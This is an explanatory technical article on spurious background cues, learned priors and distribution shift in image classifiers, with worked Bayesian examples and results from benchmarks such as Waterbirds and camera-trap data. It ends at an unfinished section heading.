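# Why learned invariance fails under distribution shift: spurious context and mismatched priors

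## Nuisance variables, invariance and distribution shift

An image classifier is a program that takes in a photograph and returns a label for what the photograph shows. Engineers train one by collecting correctly labeled photographs and adjusting the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Suppose nearly all the cows in those photographs stand in green fields, and the trained program then receives a photograph of a cow on a beach. The correct label is still "cow". *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) reports that a commercial image tagger of the time identified a cow in a pasture with a confidence of 0.99 but missed cows on a beach.

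In the beach photograph, the horns, hide and outline are object evidence, because they come from the animal itself. The sand, sea and sky are context, which means everything in the image other than the object. The most likely explanation of the mistake is that grass predicted "cow" very well in the tagger's training photographs. If so, grass was a spurious cue (one that predicts the label in training but need not do so elsewhere), and training had left the model with a prior, an expectation that cows come with grass. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also lists texture and secondary objects as spurious cues.

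### How an image comes about

Let y stand for the label, here "cow", and let z stand for a nuisance variable: something that changes the image but not the right answer, such as lighting, background or viewpoint. The image x then depends on y, on z and on chance, where chance covers whatever is left over, like which cow it was and how it held its head. (Any of those could move into z. A variable gets its own letter when someone wants to study it.)

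In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) model data generation in two steps. First, a label y and a nuisance value z are drawn together from a distribution p(y, z). Then the image x is drawn from p(x | y, z). They assume that only p(y, z) changes between distributions. Photographs of cows on sand may be more common in one dataset than another, for example, but cows on sand look the same in both. This is an idealisation, but a flexible one. If one hospital's equipment makes its mammograms look different, the assumption can still hold if the hospital's identity is treated as another nuisance variable.

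Whether something is a nuisance depends on the task, as *Visual Representations* (2014) stresses. Viewpoint is a nuisance for a program that detects objects wherever they are. For a program that sorts holiday photographs by place, the beach is the label and the cow is the nuisance. Wiles and colleagues make the same point with coloured shapes. If colour and shape are correlated in training, a model that relies on colour will do well when the task is to predict colour and badly when it is to predict shape.

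Lists of nuisances for object recognition differ slightly. *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) lists viewpoint, illumination and occlusion (something standing in front of the object). *OOD-CV* (2021), a benchmark of natural photographs, uses the object's shape, 3D pose and texture, the surrounding context and the weather, because each can vary without the others and a person can annotate them with reasonable effort. Shape is included because objects of the same category, such as two chairs, can have very different shapes.

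### What invariance is

A model f is invariant to z if

f(x(y, z)) = f(x(y, z′)) for all z and z′,

with chance held fixed. Move the cow from the field to the beach, change nothing else, and the output stays where it was.

Real models meet this condition only roughly, so a score is useful. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, use the list of numbers that a network computes just before its final answer. They measure the distance d between the lists for an image and an altered copy, and the distance b between the lists for two unrelated images. Their score is (b − d)/b, which is 1 for perfect invariance and 0 when the altered copy is as far from the original as a random other picture would be. They also use a looser notion, equivariance, which allows the output to change as long as it changes in a matching way. For example, if the cow shifts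 left, the network's internal response shifts left too.

Invariance is different from accuracy. A program that answers "cow" to every photograph is perfectly invariant to the background but useless. It shows excessive invariance, an insensitivity to differences that do change the right answer. Conversely, a program that detects only grass will look excellent on a test set whose cows all stand on grass. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* gives a more realistic example, using images from twenty camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically. Each camera is fixed at one spot, so its pictures all have nearly the same background. The model's top answer was wrong for 19.06% of images from sites in the training data and 41.04% of images from new sites, and the first error rate alone could not have predicted the second. Some of the gap may come from different animals visiting different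 sites rather than from the change in background.

Robustness to adversarial noise is different from robustness to ordinary changes that anyone might cause by nudging the camera. An adversarial perturbation is a worst case, a tiny change that an attacker searches for, image by image, because it fools a particular model. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, instead moved or resized all 1,000 test pictures by one pixel in the same way and counted how often the network's top answer changed. It changed between about 5% and 30% of the time, depending on the network and on how they had prepared the picture, although a person cannot see the difference. Those networks date from the 2010s and the figures are no guide to current models, but the distinction between adversarial and ordinary changes still applies.

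### Where invariance comes from

The evidence comes from a few types of model. A *convolutional network* slides the same small filters across the whole image and combines their responses layer by layer. A *vision transformer* cuts the image into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. A *CLIP-type model*, named after OpenAI's 2021 system, learns from captioned pictures to give an image and its description similar codes. It can then classify a photograph by picking the phrase that fits it best from several options. A *question-answering vision-language model* (VLM) passes information from the image to a language model, which writes an answer to a question such as "What animal is this?"

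Bouchacourt and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can come to ignore a nuisance variable: through its architecture, through data augmentation, or through variation in the training data.

Designers can build invariance into a model's architecture. Convolution is the standard example. Since the same filter runs at every position, a cow further to the left produces the same response further to the left, and adding up the responses over the whole image gives a total that doesn't depend on the cow's position. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) explains that a shift-invariant model treats a picture and its shifted copy as equivalent, so it needs only one of them as a training example.

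In practice, Azulay and Weiss show, this guarantee fails for most convolutional networks because they save computation by keeping only every second response, or fewer, at several stages. In one network they examined, InceptionResNetV2, this subsampling adds up to a factor of 60 in each direction, so exact invariance holds for only one shift in 3,600. A small network without subsampling was perfectly invariant on tiny images, but they thought the computation required for large images was unfeasible. A more basic limit, which Dinh and Deny (2026) point out in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, is that designers have to specify a transformation mathematically before they can build it in. They can do this for a shift or a rotation, but nobody has a formula for changing a cow's background to a beach.

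Data augmentation adds copies of the training images, altered by cropping, rotating or recolouring, and keeps their labels. It can include changes that are awkward to build into an architecture, such as the elastic distortions and crops that *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) mentions. It can also improve ordinary accuracy. Bouchacourt and colleagues found that random cropping and resizing raised the accuracy of ResNet18, a small convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from 63.5% to about 70%.

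Whether it works better to build a symmetry into the architecture or to train on augmented data seems to depend on the case. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* cites texture experiments with little training data in which a rotation-invariant architecture beat a convolutional network trained on rotated copies. By contrast, *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) cites a finding that transformers trained with augmentation can end up more equivariant than convolutional networks.

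The remaining source of invariance is variation already in the training photographs, such as cows of many sizes, at many distances, in sun and in rain. Bouchacourt and colleagues compared trained and untrained versions of ResNet18 and a vision transformer, and concluded that this variation is the main source. Augmentation added a little invariance to shifts and barely any to changes of scale. The vision transformer was slightly more shift-invariant than the convolutional network, although their designs would suggest the opposite. Training made both models less invariant to rotation. This fits the other results, because training strengthened invariance mostly to changes that explain the variation among ImageNet photographs of the same kind of object, and rotation explains little of it.

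Augmentation and natural variation are both limited to the changes that appear in the training images. Dinh and Deny demonstrated this by training a simple network on handwritten digits rotated by up to 72 degrees either way, or shifted by up to 4 pixels, and testing it on the full range. Accuracy peaked inside the training range and fell sharply outside it. Their network was minimal, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about large models, but Azulay and Weiss found the same pattern in ResNet50, a larger convolutional network, which augmentation made stable mainly within the range of changes used in training.

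They also found the problem in ImageNet, where no one had designed it. Photographers tend to centre their subject, and almost every picture of a Tibetan terrier in ImageNet is a close-up with the dog's face in the middle. A one-pixel shift had little effect on networks trained on ImageNet when a picture resembled the training photographs, but it changed their answer almost 30% of the time when the picture did not. Their explanation is that a network can reach zero training error by being invariant on the training images alone, and the training objective does not require more. So a model trained on photographs of cows on grass, snow and mud may have learned to ignore the ground, or it may only cope with those three kinds of ground.

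### Kinds of distribution shift

The training objective in question is usually empirical risk minimisation (ERM). For n training images, a loss L that is large when the answer is bad, and a model f, ERM looks for the f that minimises

(1/n) · Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)),

the average loss over the training set. The nuisance z appears nowhere in this formula. A low average is a reason to expect good answers on new images from the same distribution, and it promises nothing about images from another one. A difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift.

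If p(x | y, z) stays fixed, as Wiles and colleagues assume, then a shift can only be a change in p(y, z), that is, in which labels and nuisance values occur and in what combinations. That leaves three things to change. Here they are for a model that tells cows from camels:

| What changes | Training photographs | Photographs in use |
|---|---|---|
| How often each label occurs | Nine cows for every camel | As many camels as cows |
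| How often each nuisance value occurs | Both animals, nearly always by day | Both animals, mostly at night |
| How label and nuisance go together | Cows on grass, camels on sand | Either animal on either ground |

*Mind the GAP* (2024) gives a medical example of a change in the correlation between label and nuisance. In chest X-ray datasets, the diagnosis can correlate with the patient's age, the scanning position or the font of the text on the image, and these correlations may be absent at another hospital.

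A nuisance value can also be missing from training altogether, which Wiles and colleagues treat as the extreme case of a change in frequency. A model might therefore fail to recognize a cow on a beach because its training set had no beaches and sand is unfamiliar, or because the set had many beaches, all with camels, and the model learned to treat sand as evidence against a cow. The distinction also matters when choosing a remedy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods and found that the methods helped with some kinds of shift but not others.

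### Worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy can hide these failures, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy. They group the test images by combination of label and nuisance value, compute the accuracy for each group, and report the lowest, as *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes. Researchers have to identify a nuisance variable before they can group images by it, so this metric won't reveal failures caused by a variable nobody thought of.

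The usual example is Waterbirds, a data set that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The label is waterbird or landbird, and the nuisance variable is the background, water or land. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of each type of bird appears on its usual background in the training set, while the test set splits each type evenly between the two backgrounds. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports that the training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water.

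Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on these images with ERM. It classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On test images it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. The average can be so much higher because it weights each group's test accuracy by that group's share of the *training* set, as *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) describes. The two rare groups make up 240 of 4,795 training images, so a model that relied only on the background and got every bird in those groups wrong would still average 95%. The gap was wider on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the label is blond or dark hair and the correlated attribute is gender. The ERM model averaged 94.8% there and scored 41.1% on its worst group.

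Waterbirds isolates the effect of backgrounds less well than its design suggests. Yang and colleagues find all three kinds of shift in it, and the counts support this. The dataset has more than three landbirds for every waterbird and nearly three land backgrounds for every water background, as well as the 95% correlation between bird and background. That correlation therefore can't explain the whole drop to 60%.

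## Learned priors and the errors they predict

The Waterbirds training set is imbalanced in its bird classes, its backgrounds and how the two are paired, and a model can learn a prior from each imbalance. People tend to use the same word for all three priors, which makes it easy to correct one and assume the others are corrected too.

### Three kinds of prior

The *label prior*, p(y), is the probability the model assigns to each label before taking the input into account. A model trained mostly on landbirds will tend to predict "landbird" when a photograph is too blurred to identify the bird.

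The *context prior* is the probability the model assigns to a label given the object's surroundings, such as "waterbird" given water. It comes from differences between labels in p(z | y), the frequency of each nuisance value z among images with label y. If cows and camels appeared on grass equally often, grass would not help the model distinguish them.

The *nuisance prior*, p(z), describes which nuisance values to expect. Most photographs, for instance, are upright and show their subject in daylight. The prior matters when a model has to work out the nuisance value to interpret the object. The same shading could come from a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below, and people see a bump because they expect light from above.

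All of this information is contained in p(y, z), and each row of the earlier table of cows and camels puts one of these priors out of date. (They aren't fully independent. If cows become more common and cows still prefer grass, grass becomes more common too.)

A learned prior differs from an *inductive bias*, which is a preference that a learner's architecture or learning rule gives it before it sees any data. Convolution is one example. Retraining the same network on photographs of cows on sand should change its context prior but not its inductive bias.

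### Bayes' rule as a sum

In the standard definition, which Colombo (2017) sets out in *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate*, a prior is the probability assigned to a hypothesis before observing the data. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis were true, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. With only two labels, 1 and 0, dividing the rule for one label by the rule for the other removes the rescaling. Taking logarithms then turns the product into a sum:

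log [p(y=1 | x) / p(y=0 | x)] = log [p(x | y=1) / p(x | y=0)] + log [p(y=1) / p(y=0)]

The log posterior odds equal the log-likelihood ratio plus the log prior odds. Label 1 is more probable when the total is positive, and label 0 when it is negative.

Now split the image into object evidence e and background b, and assume that the two are independent once the label is known. The likelihood term splits as well:

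log posterior odds = log [p(e | 1) / p(e | 0)] + log [p(b | 1) / p(b | 0)] + log [p(1) / p(0)]

The last two terms add up to the log odds of the label given the background alone, so context supplies the prior for anyone who looks at the background first and the bird afterwards. Formally, though, the background term is part of the likelihood, since the background is in the image.

Waterbirds shows how the terms combine. A land background is about 19 times as likely with a landbird as with a waterbird, and landbirds are 3.3 times as common, so the odds of a landbird given land are about 62 to 1. On water, the background favours a waterbird by 19 to 1 but the label frequencies favour a landbird by 3.3 to 1, so the odds of a waterbird are only 5.7 to 1. Classifying a waterbird on land correctly therefore takes much stronger evidence from the bird itself than classifying a landbird on water, although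 the correlation between bird and background is equally strong for both.

Ordinary training pushes a network towards this calculation. In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) point out that a network that minimises one of the usual losses estimates the posterior probabilities under the training set's conditions. Those conditions include how often each label and background appears.

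### A worked example

This example uses assumed numbers and does not describe any actual model. Suppose that cows and camels are equally common, and that a single number, e, summarizes all the object evidence in a photograph. For cows, e follows a normal distribution with mean +1 and variance 1, written N(+1, 1). For camels, it follows N(−1, 1). The background matches the animal (cow on grass, camel on sand) 95% of the time.

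The log-likelihood ratio for the object evidence is 2e. Grass adds log(0.95/0.05) = log 19, about 2.94, and sand subtracts the same amount. The label term is zero because the classes are equally common. So the best rule for the training distribution predicts "cow" on grass when e is above −1.47, but on sand only when e is above +1.47. An average cow has an e of 1, so the rule doesn't predict "cow" when that cow is on sand.

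This rule is right on 99.3% of matching images, 31.8% of mismatched ones and 96.0% on average. A rule that used the object evidence alone would score 84.1% everywhere, so ignoring the background would lower accuracy on the training distribution by 12 points. If the backgrounds then become random, the first rule's accuracy drops to 65.6%, far below the 84.1% of the rule that ignores them.

The outcome depends heavily on how good the object evidence is. The table repeats the calculation with class means closer together and further apart.

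| Class means | Object evidence alone | Training-time rule, matching | Training-time rule, mismatched | Training-time rule, random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | 69.1% | 99.97% | 0.7% | 50.3% |
| ±1 | 84.1% | 99.3% | 31.8% | 65.6% |
| ±2 | 97.7% | 99.7% | 89.7% | 94.7% |

One prediction is that errors lean towards the training pattern. With means of ±1 and random backgrounds, about 99% of the rule's mistakes are on mismatched images, where it gives the label that usually went with the background in training. If a model failed only because sand was unfamiliar or the pictures were noisy, we wouldn't particularly expect its mistakes to line up with the background like this.

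These errors should also become more common as the object evidence weakens. The context prior is equally strong in every row of the table, but accuracy on mismatched images falls from 89.7% to 0.7%. The same model might therefore recognize a cow on a beach in a clear close-up but miss it at a distance or in fog. A test made up of clear, well-lit pictures can also fail to reveal a strong prior.

### Correcting for a change in label frequency

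If only the label frequencies have changed, there is a simple remedy. Saerens and colleagues start from the case-control study, in which researchers recruit, say, equal numbers of people with and without a disease. A model trained on such data has a label prior of 50%. If it is then used in a clinic where 1% of patients have the disease, the evidence in each patient's measurements still means what it did, and only the last term of the sum is wrong. The correction multiplies the model's probability for each label by new frequency divided by old frequency, and rescales:

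corrected p(y | x) ∝ model's p(y | x) × p_new(y) / p_old(y)

An output of 80% corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. The prior odds were 1 to 1 in training but are 1 to 99 in the clinic, so the corrected odds are 4 to 99, or a probability of 3.9%. The same finding that made disease likely in a sample where half the patients were sick is usually a false alarm where disease is rare.

Usually nobody knows the new frequencies, because nobody has labelled the new cases. Saerens and colleagues estimate them by a loop. They begin with the training frequencies, correct every output on the new data, take the average of the corrected outputs as a new estimate of the frequencies, and repeat until the estimate settles. (This is an instance of the expectation-maximisation or EM algorithm, a standard method for fitting models with missing information.)

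They tried it on three sets of medical measurements, training small neural networks on balanced classes and testing them where one class made up 20% of cases. Accuracy rose from 67.4% to 76.3% for diabetes, from 68.0% to 75.7% for liver disorders and from 91.3% to 92.0% for breast cancer. With the true frequencies, it would have been 78.3%, 79.1% and 92.6%. The small gain for breast cancer fits the worked example, since a network that is already right 91% of the time probably has strong evidence and depends less on its prior.

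The loop needs a model that outputs sensible probabilities, but the method Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) use in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* does not. They imagine a pneumonia detector trained on chest X-rays when 0.1% of patients had pneumonia. It flags about 0.1% of patients for months, then 5% in January. They suspect that the true rate is above 5%, because a model with an outdated prior should underestimate the probability of pneumonia in doubtful cases.

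Their solution is to measure, on labelled data from the training distribution, how often the model gives each answer for each true label. If pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in January as it did in August, these rates still hold, and the new label frequencies are those that would produce the model's current answers. Suppose, using invented numbers for their example, that the detector flags 50% of pneumonia cases and 0.05% of everyone else. It would flag the original 0.1% of patients if 0.1% had pneumonia, and 5% if 9.9% had it.

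The method works even with biased or badly calibrated models, as long as their answers differ enough between classes for the equations to have a unique solution. Every label that occurs in use must also occur in the training data. Lipton and colleagues use the same reasoning to detect a shift, because if the appearance of each class is unchanged, the mix of answers changes exactly when the mix of labels does.

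### Why that correction fails when the context changes

Both methods assume that p(x | y), the distribution of images for each label, stays fixed. A change in the relation between label and context breaks this assumption, because the images of cows include their backgrounds:

p(x | y) = Σ p(x | y, z) p(z | y), summed over the nuisance values z

Putting more of the cows on sand changes p(z | y), and therefore p(x | y), even if p(x | y, z) stays fixed.

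Suppose that in the worked example the backgrounds become random while cows and camels remain equally common. The label frequencies don't change, so the correction multiplies everything by one and accuracy stays at 65.6%.

The correction can also do harm. Suppose every photograph in use shows sand, but half the animals are still cows. The training-time rule labels 99.3% of the camels and 68.2% of the cows as camels, or 83.7% of all images. Lipton and colleagues' method would attribute all those labels to camels having become more common, and would estimate that 86.7% of the animals were camels. Adjusting the model to fit that estimate would make it predict "camel" even more often, and its accuracy on cows would fall from 31.8% to 7.9%. The shift detector would also report a change in label frequency that had not happened. (These figures again come from the assumed distributions.)

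Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, repair this by treating each combination of label and nuisance value as a label in its own right. The model learns to output probabilities for "cow on grass", "cow on sand" and so on. Since they assume that p(x | y, z) is fixed, the old correction is valid again for these combined labels:

corrected p(y, z | x) ∝ model's p(y, z | x) × p_new(y, z) / p_old(y, z)

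They estimate the new frequencies from unlabelled images with the EM loop and then add up the probabilities for each animal across backgrounds. Applied to the worked example with the right frequencies, the correction gives these accuracies:

| Matching backgrounds in use | Training-time rule | Object evidence alone | Corrected for the new context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96.0% | 84.1% | 96.0% |
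| 50% | 65.6% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 5% | 35.2% | 84.1% | 96.0% |

Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on coloured handwritten digits and chest X-rays, where they varied the correlation between label and nuisance in the test data. Ordinary models got steadily worse as the correlation moved away from its training value, while models trained for invariance performed at a constant level. The corrected models' performance followed a U-shaped curve, highest where the correlation was strong in either direction.

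This correction requires labels for the nuisance variable in the training data. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* avoids the need for those labels by dividing each class into unknown subclasses and assuming that only their frequencies change. But no correction of this type can recover object evidence that a network never learned to extract. If a model had learned to detect only grass, reweighting its outputs would not enable it to detect horns. Sun and colleagues try to prevent this problem by training the model as though all combinations of class and nuisance variable were equally common, then restoring the real frequencies afterwards.

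### Changing the statistics of the training images

So far we have treated a network as if it applied Bayes' rule. One way to test this is to change the frequencies in the training images, keep the architecture the same and see whether the network's biases change to match.

Orientation is a convenient case for studying learned priors. Photographs contain more vertical and horizontal edges than diagonal ones, and people and many other animals are better at noticing small tilts near vertical and horizontal. It is hard to tell whether experience or anatomy is responsible in an animal, but a researcher can change a network's experience by training it on rotated images.

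In *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience with nonuniform training set statistics*, Henderson and Serences (2021) trained a convolutional network, VGG-16, on three versions of ImageNet (upright, rotated by 22.5° and rotated by 45°), with four networks for each version. A circular mask faded out the borders of every image so that the frame would not add straight edges. They then showed the networks images filtered to contain one orientation at a time and compared the responses to orientations 4° apart. Their measure, Fisher information, is high when a small change in orientation changes a layer's responses by a lot relative to how much those responses vary between images with the same orientation.

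Networks trained on upright images were most sensitive near vertical and horizontal orientations. In networks trained on images rotated by 22.5° or 45°, the sensitivity peaks shifted by the same angle. Untrained networks showed little of this bias. In trained networks, it appeared in the middle and deep layers and was already pronounced after 50,000 of the 400,000 training steps.

The match was imperfect, as sensitivity peaked about 5° to either side of the most common orientations and dipped at the orientations themselves. Henderson and Serences attribute this to the many units that respond to a narrow range around a common orientation. Such a unit's response changes fastest on the flanks of its range and barely at all in the middle. They suggest that the network may be better suited to detecting common orientations than to measuring them precisely.

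In *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found the preference for vertical and horizontal orientations in VGG-16, ResNet18 and a vision transformer. It disappeared when they shuffled the trained weights. After retraining on images rotated by 45°, networks became more sensitive to diagonals but kept some extra sensitivity to vertical and horizontal. They traced this remainder to architecture, particularly to pooling responses over overlapping patches of a rectangular grid. The bias therefore came partly from the training images and partly from the architecture's inductive bias, and only retraining could separate the two.

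The colour result was easier to interpret, because a rectangular grid doesn't favour any hue. ResNet18 was more sensitive to hues that were common in ImageNet. When Benjamin and colleagues shifted the hue of every training pixel by 90° around the colour wheel, the network's sensitivity shifted correspondingly.

They also propose an explanation for how a network comes to reflect the frequencies of features in its training data. Gradient descent, the usual training method, improves a network by many small adjustments. They show mathematically that a simplified network without nonlinearities learns common, high-variance features faster than rare ones. If training stops before the network has learned the rare features equally well, it remains more sensitive to the common ones. They also trained a small nonlinear network on a task in which common and rare orientations carried the same total information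 about the labels, and it still became more sensitive to the common ones. A feature that carried no information about the labels was not learned, however common it was. *Representation Biases* reports that prevalence and order of learning also affect how strongly networks represent other kinds of features, although order doesn't explain the whole difference.

These experiments are good evidence that networks learn p(z). They measure sensitivity inside the network, so they are weaker evidence for the predictions about errors. A network that distinguishes common orientations more finely does not necessarily mistake rare orientations for common ones.

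*Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* examines an effect closer to the output, on a network's confidence in its answers. The network was more confident about images with high contrast and high noise than about images with less of both, although it was equally accurate on the two. Training it with a fixed ratio of contrast to noise removed this bias, and training it with fixed contrast and varying noise reversed it. The researchers could explain the direction of the bias from the statistics of the training images.

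Animals show a similar dependence on experience. In *Mice use robust and common strategies to discriminate natural scenes*, four mice trained on images rotated by 90° had an orientation bias that was also rotated by about 90°.

People's errors do not always lean towards the common value. For a choice between labels, Bayes' rule pushes answers towards the common one, but for an estimate on a continuous scale, such as the tilt of a line, the error can go the other way. *Neural tuning instantiates prior expectations in the human visual system* describes an account in which noise in the image pulls estimates towards the expected orientation, while noise inside the visual system pushes them away from it. In *Efficient Coding in Visual Working Memory Accounts for Stimulus-Specific Variations in Recall*, people's reports were biased away from the common orientations, vertical and horizontal, and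 this bias shrank after they had seen many diagonal lines.

### Whether a network has a prior at all

One can object that neural networks have priors only in a metaphorical sense. In a Bayesian model, p(y) is an explicit number that anyone can read or change. None of a neural network's millions of weights is the probability of a cow, and when the network outputs 80%, it may not be right 80% of the time. Colombo draws a similar contrast between theories of the mind, where the assumptions of Bayesian models are more transparent than those of networks.

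The first half of the objection is right about storage, but the predictions here don't depend on it. Saying that a network has a context prior means that its answers shift with the background as if it added such a term to the evidence. If rotating the training images had not changed the orientation bias, or if a model's errors on mismatched images were unrelated to the background, the description would be wrong for that case.

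Poor calibration is a more serious problem, though it mainly affects the size of the effect. A model is calibrated if, among the images to which it gives a probability of 80%, 80% have that label. Suppose a model outputs 94.1% where 80% would be correct, because its log odds are twice as large as they should be. Correcting from balanced classes to 1% prevalence then gives 13.9% instead of 3.9%. The correction lowers the probability, as it should, but the result is more than three times the correct value.

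The effect of inaccurate output probabilities varies. Saerens and colleagues deliberately trained networks on as few as 100 artificial cases, which made the outputs differ from the true probabilities by about 0.2 on average. The loop still estimated a class's frequency at 22% to 25% when the true figure was 20%. Sun and colleagues, who worked with larger networks and combined labels, found it important to recalibrate on labelled data from the training distribution before making any correction.

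A model that is perfectly calibrated on that distribution can still be miscalibrated when the context changes. The training-time rule in the worked example is perfectly calibrated as long as 95% of backgrounds match. With random backgrounds it is overconfident, because it still treats grass as 19-to-1 evidence for a cow.

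## Spurious context and useful context

Whether grass should count as evidence for a cow depends on what "spurious" means. Researchers use the word in at least three senses, often without saying which. These senses classify the standard examples the same way, so it is easy to miss that they classify other cases differently.

### What makes a cue spurious

One sense is causal. In the definition that Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, take from statistics, a spurious correlation is one that does not imply causation. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, build this into their account of how an image comes about. The label is the class of the foreground object, which they call causal, and the class of the background is spurious from the start. (Strictly speaking, a cow's horns don't cause it to be a cow either. The causal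 test works better as a question about editing: if someone replaced this part of the scene, would the right answer change?)

In another sense, a correlation is spurious if it is unstable. Sagawa and colleagues describe spurious correlations as rules of thumb that work for most training examples but not always, and Ye and colleagues add that the features involved tend to change when real-world data shifts. Their formal definition also requires the spurious attribute to occur with more than one label in the training set. Read literally, this excludes the worst case, because snow would not count as spurious if every snowy training photograph showed a polar bear.

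In the remaining sense, which is rarely written down, a cue is spurious if the designer doesn't want the model to use it. Sagawa and colleagues come close to this definition, because they choose the spurious attribute from prior knowledge of the task. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, they chose gender and kept the official training and test split, so gender probably predicts hair colour about as well in the test set as in training. The correlation is unwanted even though it is stable, because a hair-colour classifier that fails on blond men is a bad one, however rare blond men are.

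Three photographs illustrate how these senses differ. The first shows a cow on grass. The second, which Ying and colleagues use, shows a keyboard so blurred that it looks like a white blob until you see the office around it. The third shows a polar bear on snow.

| | Would a new background change the right answer? | Does the pairing hold wherever the model is used? | Would the designer object to the cue? |
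|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | No | No, cows also stand on beaches and in barns | Usually |
| Blurred keyboard on a desk | No | Mostly, in offices | Not if the job is to list what is in the room, but yes if it is to notice a missing keyboard |
| Polar bear on snow | No | On winter sea ice, but not in zoos or in summer | Not for a count of bears on the ice, but yes for an alarm in a town |

Under the causal test, every background is spurious, because a background can by definition change without changing the label. "Spurious" then just means "context". This definition is clear, but it doesn't distinguish harmful cues from helpful ones.

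The stability test separates the cases only after someone has said where the model will be used. It also hides the fact that "polar bears are on snow" may hold across the whole Arctic while "snow means polar bear" does not. In a program that tells polar bears from brown bears, snow is strong evidence of a polar bear. If huskies are added to the list of labels, snow becomes much weaker evidence, although nothing about polar bears has changed.

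The most useful definition of "spurious" for distribution shift is the one applied to the grass at the outset (predictive in training, but not necessarily elsewhere), because it concerns whether a cue is stable. By this definition, the desk is context but is not spurious if the model is only ever used in the office. The colour of a cow's hide is part of the cow rather than context, yet it may be spurious and mislead a model trained on only one breed. The designer's goals come in separately, when someone decides which errors to care about.

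### Early evidence: moving the camera, swapping the background

*Recognition in Terra Incognita*, the camera-trap study in which errors more than doubled at new sites, used 57,868 images of 15 classes of animal from the American Southwest. The researchers used ten sites for training, one for validation, and nine for the test on new sites. At the training sites, they trained on pictures from even days and tested on those from odd days, so that both sets covered the same seasons. Each site had its own mix of species, so a network could have learned to associate a particular boulder with raccoons. But the overall mix was similar in the two test sets, and the researchers doubt that a change in species frequencies explains the higher error at new sites.

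It is harder to say how much of the gap between familiar and new sites comes from the background. Cropping every picture to a box around the animal reduced errors to 8.14% at familiar sites and 19.56% at new ones. Even with most of the background removed, the error rate was more than twice as high at new sites. The strip of background left in the box may matter, but so may the light and the camera angle, which also differ between sites. Finding the animal suffered less than naming it. A detector that only had to draw the box scored about 77% at familiar sites and about 71% at new ones. Adding more training pictures from the same places helped little. Accuracy on cropped animals at new sites was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. *WildIng* (2026) tests on the same data set, together with pictures from the Serengeti, to study what happens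 when a model moves to another region.

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested how backgrounds affect image classification. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, cut out the foregrounds with a segmentation tool, and pasted each onto a background from another photograph. In one version the new background came from the same class, and in another it came from a class chosen at random. Both versions have the same rough edges, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's class.

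Among the networks trained on ImageNet, the one with the smallest gap between same-class and random backgrounds scored 96.2% on the original photographs, 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. Cutting and pasting lowered its accuracy by about 14 points, and removing the class information in the background lowered it by another 6. Without the same-class control, the whole 20-point drop would have seemed to come from the background.

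The difference was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for networks trained on the nine classes only. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why ImageNet training helped. Training on finer classes reduced the difference by only 2.3 points, and a larger training set barely changed it. The researchers also trained networks on backgrounds alone, with the object blacked out or covered by a strip of its surroundings. These networks labelled around 40% to 50% of images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. For 87.5% of foregrounds, the researchers found at least one background that made a network answer with the background's class. They searched through backgrounds to find these failures, so this worst-case figure is weak evidence of how often a network fails on ordinary photographs.

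Waterbirds appeared at about the same time. Its makers, Sagawa and colleagues, wanted to control the correlation itself. They started from bird photographs that came with a pixel-level outline of each bird. They counted seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds and everything else as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo or broadleaf forests. The dataset includes 1,199 validation and 5,794 test images, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023). The validation set is balanced like the test set. A real project would usually have to take its validation images from the same skewed source as its training images, which would make it harder to tune a model for the rare groups.

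The network reached the baseline score of 60.0% on the worst group after 300 passes through the training data. After a single pass, it averaged 93.8% but scored 6.7% on the worst group, so it was close to a classifier that uses only the background. With a strong penalty on large weights, which kept it from fitting every training image, it averaged 95.7% and scored 21.3% on the worst group.

### Grading the mismatch

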